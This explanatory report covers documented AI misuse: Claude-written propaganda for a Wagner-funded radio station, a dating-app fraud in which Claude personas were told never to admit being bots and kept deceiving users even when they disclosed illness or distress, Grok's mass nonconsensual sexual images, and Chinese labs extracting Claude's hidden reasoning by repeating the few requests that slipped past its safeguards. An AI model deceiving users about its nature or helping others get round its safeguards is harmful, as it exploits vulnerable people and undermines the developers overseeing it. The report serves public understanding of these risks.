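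Operations with an established outlet reached more people. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking user produced material for Radio Lengo Songo, a station that the Russian mercenary company Wagner had created and funded. Claude wrote scripts and posts, as well as employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. It refused to name real people as militants in a story meant to provoke action against them, so the user attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. On a six-level scale of reach, Anthropic placed this operation at level four and the French network at level two. The difference came from the radio station, which did not depend on Claude.

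### Checking Anthropic's account

As with its hacking cases, Anthropic chose what to publish and saw little beyond its own platform. It usually had to infer what users were trying to achieve. It also benefits from appearing vigilant, and the biological cases support its arguments for trusted access and for keeping customers' data. These are reasons to be cautious about its claims about users' motives and how well its safeguards worked.

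The report also contains much that makes Anthropic look bad. Claude wrote code to help biology requests avoid its own refusals, and it helped Chinese security bodies across many sessions. One banned operator returned within days, and the surveillance platform in Mali is still running. These admissions are easier to believe than the claims of success because Anthropic had little reason to invent them.

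Outsiders have confirmed parts of some cases. Anthropic's investigation in the Central African Republic began with a tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner, which also confirmed the identities of people in the network. A Kenyan case began with a tip from OpenAI. Anthropic's findings about a commercial surveillance company match a 2023 investigation by the journalism network Forbidden Stories. In one of the Russian propaganda cases, a published post matched Claude's text exactly. But only Anthropic could see what the users had asked Claude to do, and it sometimes saw this before an operation had produced anything public.

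No comparable check exists for the biological cases. Weber and Monarez reviewed the report, which is a much weaker test than examining the logs. Anthropic says identifying the scientists or their laboratories could expose them to harm, which is a good reason not to publish their names. But Anthropic could still let independent specialists examine the records in confidence and say whether they agree with its conclusions. Gounder notes that no US law required Anthropic to publish the cases. A developer that finds similar projects in its logs can therefore choose not to disclose them.

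## Fraud and sexual-image abuse: cases and loss figures

A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on a network of over 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. According to Anthropic, which banned the studio's accounts, the personas talked to at least 25,000 people and handled about 2.36 million messages in two weeks of April 2026.

### How the dating apps worked

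The apps targeted users in the United States. About three quarters of the profiles shown to users were AI personas and the rest belonged to real people, but users could not tell which were which. Matching and messaging used up an allowance, and users bought more with in-app coins. The apps therefore made money by keeping users talking to the personas, without the request for a loan or an investment that ends the usual romance scam.

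The studio instructed Claude never to admit that it was automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to take each conversation through a fixed series of stages. The apps' own software invented likes and profile visitors, and tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot.

Claude could not appear on a live video call or follow someone on social media, so the studio paid gig workers per message, call and follow to convince users that the apps were genuine. The workers wrote little themselves. A small model from another company suggested three replies, and the worker tapped one.

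### Why no single exchange revealed the fraud

The studio's instructions read like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, which also tell a model to stay in character. Customers of those apps, however, know they are talking to a machine. The dating apps were fraudulent because they promised real people and charged users to talk to bots. The promise was in the advertising and the charges were in the payment system, neither of which was part of any request to Claude.

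Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled. In a few of them, its reasoning identified a harm, including when users mentioned a serious illness or acute distress, but it still answered as the persona. Claude did not recognise the business as a fraud because it lacked information, but that doesn't fully excuse these replies.

Someone who saw all the traffic together would have noticed thousands of characters following similar instructions. But the studio reached Claude mostly through Chinese resellers and throwaway accounts, so the evidence was spread across many accounts. It also deceived the app stores by hiding its outside payment pages while Apple and Google reviewed the apps.

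### The romance-scam service of 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes an earlier service, a Telegram bot for running romance scams. The bot had more than 10,000 monthly users, communicated mainly in Chinese, and helped users write messages to targets in the United States, Japan and Korea. It offered models from several companies and advertised Claude as the "high EQ model", meaning that it had high emotional intelligence.

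Anthropic says the dating network operated at a much larger scale than the bot. That depends on what one counts, because the bot's 10,000 users were its customers, while the 25,000 people on the dating apps were targets. If only one in five of the bot's customers was an active scammer who wrote to 20 people a month, together they would have reached 40,000 people a month. The clearer change is that the dating personas ran by themselves, whereas the bot's customers still had to find their targets and hold the conversations.

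Other criminals in the 2025 report used Claude for parts of fraud that victims never see. One built profiles of potential victims from stolen browsing data, another maintained a shop that checked and resold stolen credit cards, and a third ran a service that supplied false identities. North Korean workers used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at technology companies, although they apparently could not do the work themselves. Their employers may pay them for months and never report a loss.

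### What Americans and Australians reported losing

Americans can report online crime to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts just over a million complaints and losses of $20.9 billion, up 26% from 2024. Fraud accounts for $17.7 billion of the losses. For the first time, the report includes a category for complaints related to AI, which number 22,364 and involve $893 million in losses.

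| Type of crime | Total reported loss | Loss in AI-related complaints | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and other confidence fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Employment fraud | $363 million | $13 million | 3.5% |
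| All complaints | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

In business email compromise, criminals break into or imitate a company's email and redirect its payments.

Australia's official figures for scam losses combine reports from victims with data from banks, a financial regulator and a victim support charity, with duplicates removed where possible. The National Anti-Scam Centre's *Targeting scams* (2026) puts losses in 2025 at A$2.18 billion, up 7.8% from the year before but about 30% below the A$3.1 billion lost in 2022. Losses to investment scams fell by 11.4% and losses to romance scams by 10.8%. The breakdown by type of scam has no category for AI.

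### Why these figures cannot give AI's share

The FBI counts a complaint as AI-related if the information in it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence", whether or not the criminal used AI. A fake investment in an AI company would presumably count, even if a person wrote every message. This could partly explain why investment fraud makes up 71% of the AI-related losses, although the FBI also describes scammers promoting such schemes with AI-generated videos of celebrities and chief executives.

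The definition also misses every case in which the victim did not notice the AI or did not mention it. Someone who spent $200 on a dating app without learning that the matches were bots has no reason to complain. Fluent AI-written text is especially hard to recognise. A victim may discover that a voice was cloned when the real relative calls, but a well-written email from a model looks like one from a person. This may partly explain why so few complaints about business email compromise mention AI.

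The FBI argues that the gap between the $632 million in AI-related investment losses and the total of more than $8 billion shows that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. Victims surely do miss a lot of it, but the gap is not evidence of how much, because the same gap would appear if most investment scammers had used no AI.

Even a correct count of AI-related fraud would include cloned voices and faked videos, which criminals can make with specialised software, as well as conversations written by a language model. The FBI's category does not separate these or show which company's model the criminal used.

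Many victims also never file a complaint. The Consumer Federation of America has tried to correct for this. Its estimates, reported in beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), are $148.2 billion in total losses for 2025 and $6.3 billion for AI-enabled fraud. Both figures are about seven times the FBI's, so AI's share stays at roughly 4%, and the correction provides no new information about how often criminals use AI.

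Under-reporting seems less common in Australia, where an official survey found that about 71% of people who experienced a scam had reported it to an authority or been contacted by one. The National Anti-Scam Centre thinks many of the others lost little or nothing, but notes that shame may stop some victims of costly romance scams from reporting them. The Australian and American loss totals are hard to compare because the Australian total includes losses that banks recorded, while the American one depends on victims filing complaints.

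Trends can also differ between sources within one country. Scamwatch, the Australian government's reporting website, recorded a 21.8% rise in romance scam losses in 2025, according to the National Anti-Scam Centre's *Understand how criminals exploit online relationships and inflict heartache*, but the combined national figure for romance scams fell that year. Official figures could therefore be used to support or dispute the claim that AI was making romance scams worse.

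### Losses before and after chatbots

Losses were already rising quickly before criminals had capable chatbots. The FBI's total rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only in the last weeks of that period. The total then took three years to double again, reaching $20.9 billion. Percentage growth has therefore slowed since chatbots became common, although the average annual increase grew slightly, from about $3.1 billion to $3.5 billion.

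Losses were already growing before 2022, so it would be a mistake to attribute the whole increase since then to AI. Much of the money now leaves victims' accounts as cryptocurrency, and complaints involving cryptocurrency report $11.4 billion in losses. The number of people who know where to complain may also have changed. The earlier growth does not rule out an effect from AI, because losses might have levelled off without it.

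In Australia, by contrast, losses fell by about a third between 2022 and 2024, even though the same models were available to people who targeted Australians. The country created its National Anti-Scam Centre in July 2023, and its telephone companies block scam calls and texts, including more than 490 million calls in 2025. Better prevention can apparently outweigh whatever AI adds, at least for a time, though nobody knows how far losses would have fallen without AI.

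In Australia, the number of scam reports with a financial loss rose by 11.2% in 2025, while the median loss reported to Scamwatch fell from A$500 to A$400. One would expect this if scams were getting cheaper to run, because a criminal who pays almost nothing for each conversation can afford to pursue small sums. But a change in the mix of scams, such as more fake online shops, could produce the same pattern.

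### Grok's sexual images

Loss figures are almost useless for measuring sexual abuse. The FBI's AI category includes 214 complaints about crimes against children, with combined losses of $9,866. Making sexual images of real people without their consent, the other high-volume abuse of commercial models, has to be measured by the number of images.

The largest known episode began at the end of December 2025 on the social network X, whose owner, xAI, makes the chatbot Grok. Grok had an account on X and would edit photos when users asked it to in public posts. On 31 December, Elon Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Large numbers of users then asked Grok to undress women and children in real photos, and it posted the results publicly.

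Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. These counts come from *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026). They used one AI model to find women in 525,000 of the images and another to judge whether the images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.

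The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, gave a higher estimate of about three million. It found that 65% of a random sample of 20,000 images were sexualised and applied that share to the 4.6 million images Grok made over 11 days, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The nonprofit counted men and children as well as women, and treated any picture of a person in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, which explains much of the difference.

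A third analysis supports the lower estimate. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) examined more than 20,000 images and found people in minimal clothing in 53% of them. Of those people, 81% appeared to be women. If that proportion also holds for images, about 43% of them showed women in minimal clothing, close to the newspaper's 41%.

The estimate for children is less certain. The Center for Countering Digital Hate found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, which scales up to more than 23,000 on one website over 11 days. Sampling error could put the true figure anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000, and errors in judging age from a picture could move it further.

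None of these three estimates measures how many images showed real people who had not consented. Some users were editing pictures of themselves, and others may have asked for invented characters. The Guardian reported that a researcher at Trinity College Dublin examined a sample of roughly 500 posts and found that nearly three quarters were requests for nonconsensual images of real women or minors. The sample is small, but it suggests that abuse was the feature's main use.

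### How X restricted the feature

X limited Grok's image creation to paying users on 8 January. Conger and colleagues report that this significantly reduced the number of images, but paying users could still make them. About a week later, X announced that nobody could use Grok's account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis, though it still produced images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

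The new rules covered only Grok's public account. On 22 January, Grok's separate app and website still let people make sexual images in private. Such images are less visible, which spares victims some public humiliation but makes the images harder for victims and researchers to discover.

Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States began investigating whether Grok's sexualized images broke the law. But Grok kept operating in the United States with little government intervention, according to Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026).

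### How much of the harm frontier models add

Most fraud does not need a frontier model. In the trials described earlier, models from 2024 and early 2025 could write effective phishing emails and keep up a friendship for a week. If open-weight models lag behind frontier models as little in conversation as they do in hacking, scammers can now run a model of that quality on their own computers.

The dating network used a small model to write the gig workers' replies, where weaker AI was good enough. It used Claude for the conversations that ran without a person, which suggests that quality mattered there, or that resellers made Claude cheap enough for the choice not to matter. Nobody outside the studio knows whether a free model would have kept users paying for as long. The published scam experiments don't show this either, because they compared models with people or with real scam messages,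 not a frontier model with a free one.

Cryptocurrency investment fraud cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, more than any other kind of fraud. According to the FBI, criminal groups in Southeast Asia run much of it and force victims of human trafficking to write to targets. These groups were very profitable before they had good chatbots. AI may let them reach more people with the same workforce, but it would be wrong to count all of their takings as harm from AI.

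The official statistics are compatible with very different estimates of how much frontier models added to fraud losses, as two hypothetical calculations show. Suppose language models played a part in 30% of the $17.7 billion in reported fraud and increased the amount stolen in those scams by 20%, and open-weight models could have produced 90% of this increase. Frontier models would then have added about $90 million, or 0.5% of the total. If language models instead played a part in 60% of the fraud and doubled the amount stolen, and open-weight models could have produced only half of the increase, frontier models would have added about $2.7 billion, or 15%.

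The evidence that the hosted product added to the harm is better in Grok's case. The number of images Grok posted rose 14-fold from one nine-day period to the next, although older software for undressing people in photos was available throughout. Most of the people who joined in had presumably not been making such images elsewhere the week before. Still, Oliver Marsh of the research group AlgorithmWatch points out in *Sexualized images on X* that the problem on X extends well beyond Grok.

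Ease and publicity seem to have mattered more than the model's ability. A Grok user could create an image by replying to a woman's post, without special software, and the result appeared in public where she and her followers could see it. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, hosted about 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. By the newspaper's estimate, Grok posted more than four times that many sexualised images of women on an average day, though still images and videos are not equivalent.

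## Forecasts and company thresholds that rank the risks

Fraud statistics count dollars and the studies of Grok counted images, but there is nothing to count for an epidemic started with a model's help, because none has happened. To compare such different harms, one can estimate what models add to each:

added harm = attempts × rise in the chance of success × harm of a success.

Uplift is the increase in an attempt's chance of success, measured in percentage points. Some attempts happen only because a model made them easy. These had no chance of success before, so their uplift is their entire chance of success now. This matters most for fraud, where models probably help criminals mainly by letting them make more attempts.

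### A worked example

All the inputs in this example are invented.

| | Biological attack | Fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 2 | 100 million |
| Rise in the chance of success | 0.1 percentage points | 0.1 percentage points |
| Harm of a success | $5 trillion | $20,000 |
| Added harm per year | $10 billion | $2 billion |

In this example, the rare biological catastrophe adds five times as much expected harm as the fraud. But if the model raises the biological attackers' chance of success by only 0.01 percentage points, the expected harm from their attacks falls to $1 billion, which is less than the harm from fraud.

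No feasible trial could tell those two inputs apart. Suppose an attacker without a model succeeds one time in 1,000. A trial would need about 23,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 0.1 percentage points, and about 1.6 million in each group for a rise of 0.01 points. Active Site's laboratory trial had 153 people in total.

With the inputs in the table, models cause one extra successful biological attack every 500 years on average, so any given decade has a 98% chance of passing without one. A decade without such an attack is therefore weak evidence that the risk is small.

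### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

Since neither trials nor records can supply these inputs, researchers have asked people to estimate the risk directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biosecurity and biology, most of them with doctorates, and 22 "superforecasters", who have strong records in forecasting tournaments. Both groups estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, then estimated it again for 13 scenarios in which models had particular abilities.

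The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if models could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Superforecasters gave similar answers. Taken at face value, the increase of 1.2 percentage points means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year. But the forecast does not isolate the effect of the models, because a world in which they match top virologists would probably differ in other ways that affect the risk.

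The experts' estimates depended heavily on safeguards. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if models enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Under the same assumption, the estimate fell to 0.4% if frontier models had to stay proprietary and resist attempts to get around their safeguards, and if major economies made DNA suppliers screen customers and orders. These measures would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk, but no developer could put them all in place alone, because they include a ban on open-weight frontier models and new rules for DNA suppliers.

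Most experts expected models to reach the abilities the survey asked about between 2030 and 2040, but OpenAI's o3 matched the top virologists on the test by April 2025, within months of the survey. If the experts' conditional answers were a good guide, forecasts for 2028 should then have moved towards 1.5%.

A later survey suggests that they did not. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about nearly the same event, and the median forecast was again 0.3%. The mix of people was different, so the comparison is rough. Forecasters may have started to put less weight on test scores, or people may change their minds less than they predict.

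The median doesn't show how widely the forecasters disagreed. A quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times higher. Expected harm depends on the average probability, which is determined mostly by the highest answers. Even averaging just the median and the two quartiles gives 0.44%, almost 50% higher than the median alone. Two analysts using the same survey could therefore rank biology differently, depending on whether they use the median or the mean.

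Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again after learning that models had not helped novices complete Active Site's core laboratory tasks. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the epidemic risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 forecasters who had predicted the trial most accurately, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

Virologists made the least accurate predictions about the trial. Their median forecast was that 40% of the novices with models would finish. The superforecasters' median was 16%, and 5.2% actually finished. The groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant, but the result is still a reason not to assume that specialists estimate the larger risk better than skilled generalists do.

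If a repeat of the trial instead found that 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without, the forecasters' median estimate of the epidemic risk would be 0.7%. But they expected only 7% of novices to succeed with models in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Those predictions may be too low, since newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that held novices back in 2025.

Parry and colleagues also found that the estimates were closer together in the second round. But the forecasters had seen one another's answers as well as the trial's results, so part of the agreement may be imitation. The study's definition of "human-caused" also includes laboratory accidents, so some of the baseline risk doesn't come from attackers.

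This survey counted an outbreak if it caused at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. If the two thresholds are equally bad, each death counts as $10 million. On that scale, an increase in risk from 0.3% to 0.7% adds at least $4 billion a year in expected harm. That is more than either of the previous section's hypothetical estimates of what frontier models add to American fraud losses, which were about $90 million and $2.7 billion. But the $4 billion assumes a fivefold laboratory uplift that no trial has found, and it covers the whole world rather than just the United States.

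### Estimates for hacking and fraud

Official assessments of hacking tend to predict how it will change but not by how much. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, for example, expects AI to make attacks faster and more numerous, but that forecast can't be used in the formula without a number.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes a way to estimate risks numerically. It breaks a scenario into parameters and links each one to a measure of what models can do. Experts then give a best guess and a range for each parameter at several levels of model ability. Two people who rank hacking differently can then see whether they disagree about the number of attempts or the chance of success. The method also uses language models as simulated experts. Agreement between the simulated and human experts would be weak confirmation of the estimates, because language models learn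 from what experts have written.

### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, compares the risks without calculating a total for each. It distinguishes risks that already cause visible harm from those that are uncertain but potentially severe. More than 100 independent experts, nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, guided the work, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*.

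Fraud and sexual-image abuse are among the visible harms. AAP's press release about the report, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, says criminals increasingly use deepfakes for scams. It also cites a study of 20 popular apps for undressing people in photos, 19 of which specialised in undressing women. In biology, the report finds that models can write laboratory instructions and help troubleshoot experiments. But it describes substantial uncertainty about how much this raises the real risk, given the practical barriers to making a weapon, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

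Hacking falls between these groups, since criminals already use models but the worst attacks remain hypothetical. In February, the report concluded that fully autonomous attacks "remain limited" because models could not reliably complete long sequences of steps, as TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds* explains. That conclusion is now out of date, at least for networks without a security team watching. By December, OpenAI's two Astra models had taken over the AI Security Institute's hardest practice network in 23 of 24 attempts.

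### Which harms have thresholds

Developers have to decide which harms justify delaying or restricting a model. Their safety frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger protection. The thresholds a company chooses show which harms it puts first.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, defined as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It sets thresholds for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A risk qualifies only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm is either immediate or impossible to remedy. In biology, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop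 a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process without people.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a similar list but adds manipulation:

| Type of harm | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | High and Critical thresholds | Critical level, plus a lower one for less severe attacks |
| Cyberattacks | High and Critical thresholds | Critical level |
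| Large-scale manipulation | No threshold | Exploratory critical level |
| Ordinary fraud and sexual-image abuse | No threshold | No threshold |
| Copying of the model | No threshold | No threshold |

Fraud would probably fail OpenAI's severity test, since all the fraud reported to the FBI in 2025 came to $17.7 billion. But it might well pass the novelty test, because OpenAI counts an outcome as new if frontier AI makes it possible at a larger scale, at a lower cost or for a different kind of attacker. A scam that uses AI to hold thousands of conversations at once fits that definition.

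OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, saying that it did not meet the criteria and that many of its problems need solutions across society. The company now handles persuasion through usage rules and investigations of misuse. But its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and European law, covers harmful manipulation. Which risks are listed as priorities therefore depends partly on whether the company or a legislator chooses them.

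Google DeepMind recommends the same level of security for models that reach its critical level in weapons, hacking or manipulation. It argues against stricter security for manipulation because the harm would develop more slowly and society could defend itself. It expects automated defences to help against hacking, but considers some weapons much harder to defend against. The manipulation threshold requires harm on a severe scale, so a network of fake dating profiles would be unlikely to reach it.

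Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect in July, has a similar focus. Anthropic (2026) describes it as a voluntary framework for reducing catastrophic risks. This year Anthropic revised the thresholds for new chemical and biological weapons and for AI that speeds up AI research, according to its log of changes (Anthropic, 2026). But a company also acts against harms below its thresholds. For example, Anthropic banned the dating-app studio without needing to show that it threatened a catastrophe.

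Copying is hard to rank with the formula because any harm to the public comes later, from what people do with the copied model.

### Baselines and rivals

OpenAI judges uplift in biology against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI as its baseline. A model can therefore cross a threshold even if a free model already offers the same help. These baselines suit a warning system, because each new model would look harmless if it were compared only with the last one.

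When deciding what safeguards a model needs, however, both companies consider what their rivals offer. If another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. To do so, it must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it, and remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind likewise reasons that its own release adds little risk if similar models have few safeguards. This follows from the formula, but it means the least careful developer can weaken other developers' standards.

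### A threshold in use

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cyber capabilities. At this level, OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. It also extended its monitoring, which took computing power equal to roughly 20% of that being monitored, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the threshold. Two days later it released the model broadly, with stronger protections against harmful cyber activity, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

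The threshold changed how OpenAI developed and protected the model, and the monitoring bill suggests that the company took it seriously. But OpenAI still released the model only 27 days after the first warning. During the episode, the company said it would revise the framework.

### Catastrophes first or present harm first

OpenAI says it set a high bar so that "the most severe risks receive attention commensurate with their magnitude". Google DeepMind (2025) similarly aims to address risks in proportion to their severity. People who prioritise catastrophes stress that some harms leave no chance to learn from mistakes. Banks can sometimes recover stolen money, and Australia's scam losses fell by about a third in two years as its defences improved, but nobody can reverse an epidemic after it has killed 100,000 people. OpenAI adds that a new kind of severe harm may need strong safeguards even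 though it has never happened, because past experience provides little information about it.

Those who put present harm first point to people it has already hurt, such as women whom Grok users undressed in photos. They argue that each injury matters, whether or not the cases add up to a national disaster. They also distrust rankings based on guesses. If the imagined catastrophe is large enough, even a tiny probability of it outweighs any number of known victims, and the 200-fold gap in the survey shows that evidence constrains that probability only loosely.

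The standard of evidence in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) supports this distrust. The paper argues that confident claims about whether AI increases biological risk need both a sound account of how the harm would happen and a robust way to test it. The Grok episode comes much closer to meeting that standard than any forecast of an epidemic does. The evidence on fraud meets only half of it, because investigators know how criminals use models but not how much more money they make by doing so.

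The case for putting catastrophes first is strongest for irreversible decisions, such as publishing a model's parameters. It is weaker for spending decisions, because the formula measures how much harm a model adds, not how much a safeguard would prevent. In the invented example, biological attacks added $10 billion in harm and fraud added $2 billion. If the same budget could prevent either 10% of the biological harm or 80% of the fraud, it would be better spent on fraud, where it would prevent $1.6 billion of harm rather than $1 billion.

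## Detected campaigns to copy models through their APIs

According to Anthropic, operators linked to Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, had more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 and used them to train Alibaba's models. This is the largest copying campaign Anthropic has measured. American developers have complained of such copying since early 2025, and by autumn 2026 Anthropic and the US government had between them accused eight Chinese companies of it.

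### The disclosures in order

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, surprised the industry in January 2025 with R1, a cheap model that was good at reasoning. OpenAI soon said it suspected DeepSeek of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models, and it accused the company again in a memo to Congress in February 2026. Google reported an attack on its Gemini models the same month. According to Lawfare, the attack involved 100,000 queries, far fewer than the campaigns that followed.

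Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) gave the first figures for individual labs. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

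In June, Anthropic wrote to two senators accusing Alibaba of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities. The letter cited more than 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, according to Freifeld (2026), *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. Anthropic's September report on misuse described campaigns by seven labs. On September 8, the US National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the FBI named six companies in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). Both documents name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax and Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai. Anthropic's report also names Xiaomi and SenseTime, and the advisory also names StepFun.

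Anthropic's counts are the only detailed ones. The daily averages below are its totals divided by the number of days in each period, counting "May to July" as three full months.

| Lab | Disclosed (2026) | Period | Exchanges | Average per day | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | No dates | Over 150,000 | – | No separate figure |
| Moonshot | February | No dates | Over 3.4 million | – | Hundreds |
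| MiniMax | February | No dates | Over 13 million | – | No separate figure |
| Alibaba | June | 22 April to 5 June | Over 28.8 million | 640,000 | Almost 25,000 |
| Alibaba | September | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million | Nearly 5,000 in one of two pools |
| Moonshot | September | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
| DeepSeek | September | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 | No figure |
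| Zhipu | September | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 | 273 in one ten-day period |
| Xiaomi | September | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 | Over 1,500 |

Anthropic gave no volumes for SenseTime, or for MiniMax's later activity.

The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly 12 times February's total. The two totals can't be used to calculate a growth rate, because the February figures have no dates and Anthropic has since improved its detectors. The periods covered also differ so much in length that the totals can mislead. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily traffic was more than three times as heavy. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), from the Washington think tank SCSP, cautions that Anthropic's earlier counts are a provider's allegations that nobody has independently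 verified. The later counts are also unverified allegations from the provider.

The two Alibaba counts overlap in May and early June, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. Even if all 28.8 million exchanges in the first count fell after 1 May, about 122 million of those in the second count took place in the 56 days after 5 June. That is 2.2 million a day, more than three times the average in the first count. Either Alibaba sped up after Anthropic caught it, or Anthropic later found traffic it had missed.

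An exchange also doesn't necessarily produce a training example. Moonshot and DeepSeek used Claude to answer some of their own customers, and Anthropic says only that Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of those exchanges. Zhipu used most of its traffic in one ten-day period to clean up material it had already collected.

### What the labs wanted

Most of the campaigns targeted the skills that make frontier models commercially valuable: writing software, using tools, and working through long tasks without supervision. Alibaba also sought help with kernels, the low-level programs that make AI chips run efficiently. Moonshot wanted material on analysing images and operating a computer.

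The labs particularly wanted Claude's hidden reasoning traces. Anthropic says that Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu got Claude to reveal some of these traces and turned them into training data. One lab, which Anthropic does not name, first ran a trial of more than 12,000 requests. The safeguards stopped the vast majority, but some got through, and the lab then ran a larger campaign using what had worked. A filter that blocks nearly every attempt can therefore still fail, because a copier can repeat the few successful ones as often as its accounts allow.

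Some labs used Claude for more than collecting answers. DeepSeek had Claude grade responses against a marking scheme, which supplies the rewards that reinforcement learning needs. It also asked Claude to answer politically sensitive questions in ways that would pass Chinese censorship, probably to train its own models to avoid such subjects. A lab can also benefit from Claude's help without training on its answers. Alibaba used Claude to help build its systems for developing models, and SenseTime had Claude write its copying software and monitor its training runs.

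Zhipu's campaign is the most worrying for security. Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, the company tried to copy the hacking skills of American models. It started with Claude Fable but gave up when the cyber safeguards spoiled the results. It then moved to another American developer's best model, and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade that model's answers. Anthropic says Zhipu's staff chose these two models because they judged the safeguards to be weaker. Zhipu could therefore still collect the same kind of material despite Fable's safeguards.

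### The trade in saved conversations

A developer copying a model needs good questions as well as good answers, and millions of realistic questions are hard to invent. Real users supply them for free. A programmer who asks a model to fix a bug provides the code and the error message, and often goes through several rounds of correction with the model. This is the kind of task a lab wants its own model to learn.

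This is why the conversations that some resellers secretly save are worth buying. SenseTime's training material included conversations bought from data vendors, who got them from apps and routing services that people used to access Claude. A buyer may never have an account that Anthropic could ban.

Anthropic also says MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company that hides the connection. The service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and Anthropic concludes that MiniMax created it to harvest conversations. The hidden ownership is suspicious, but the choice of models is weak evidence, because Chinese customers can get Chinese models directly and any reseller there would concentrate on American ones.

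Three labs sent their own customers' conversations to Claude. Moonshot silently sent some requests meant for its Kimi models to Claude and showed users Claude's answers. It relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. DeepSeek did the same to selected people using its models through programming tools. Xiaomi answered its users with its own MiMo models, but saved the conversations and later replayed them through Claude to produce better training data.

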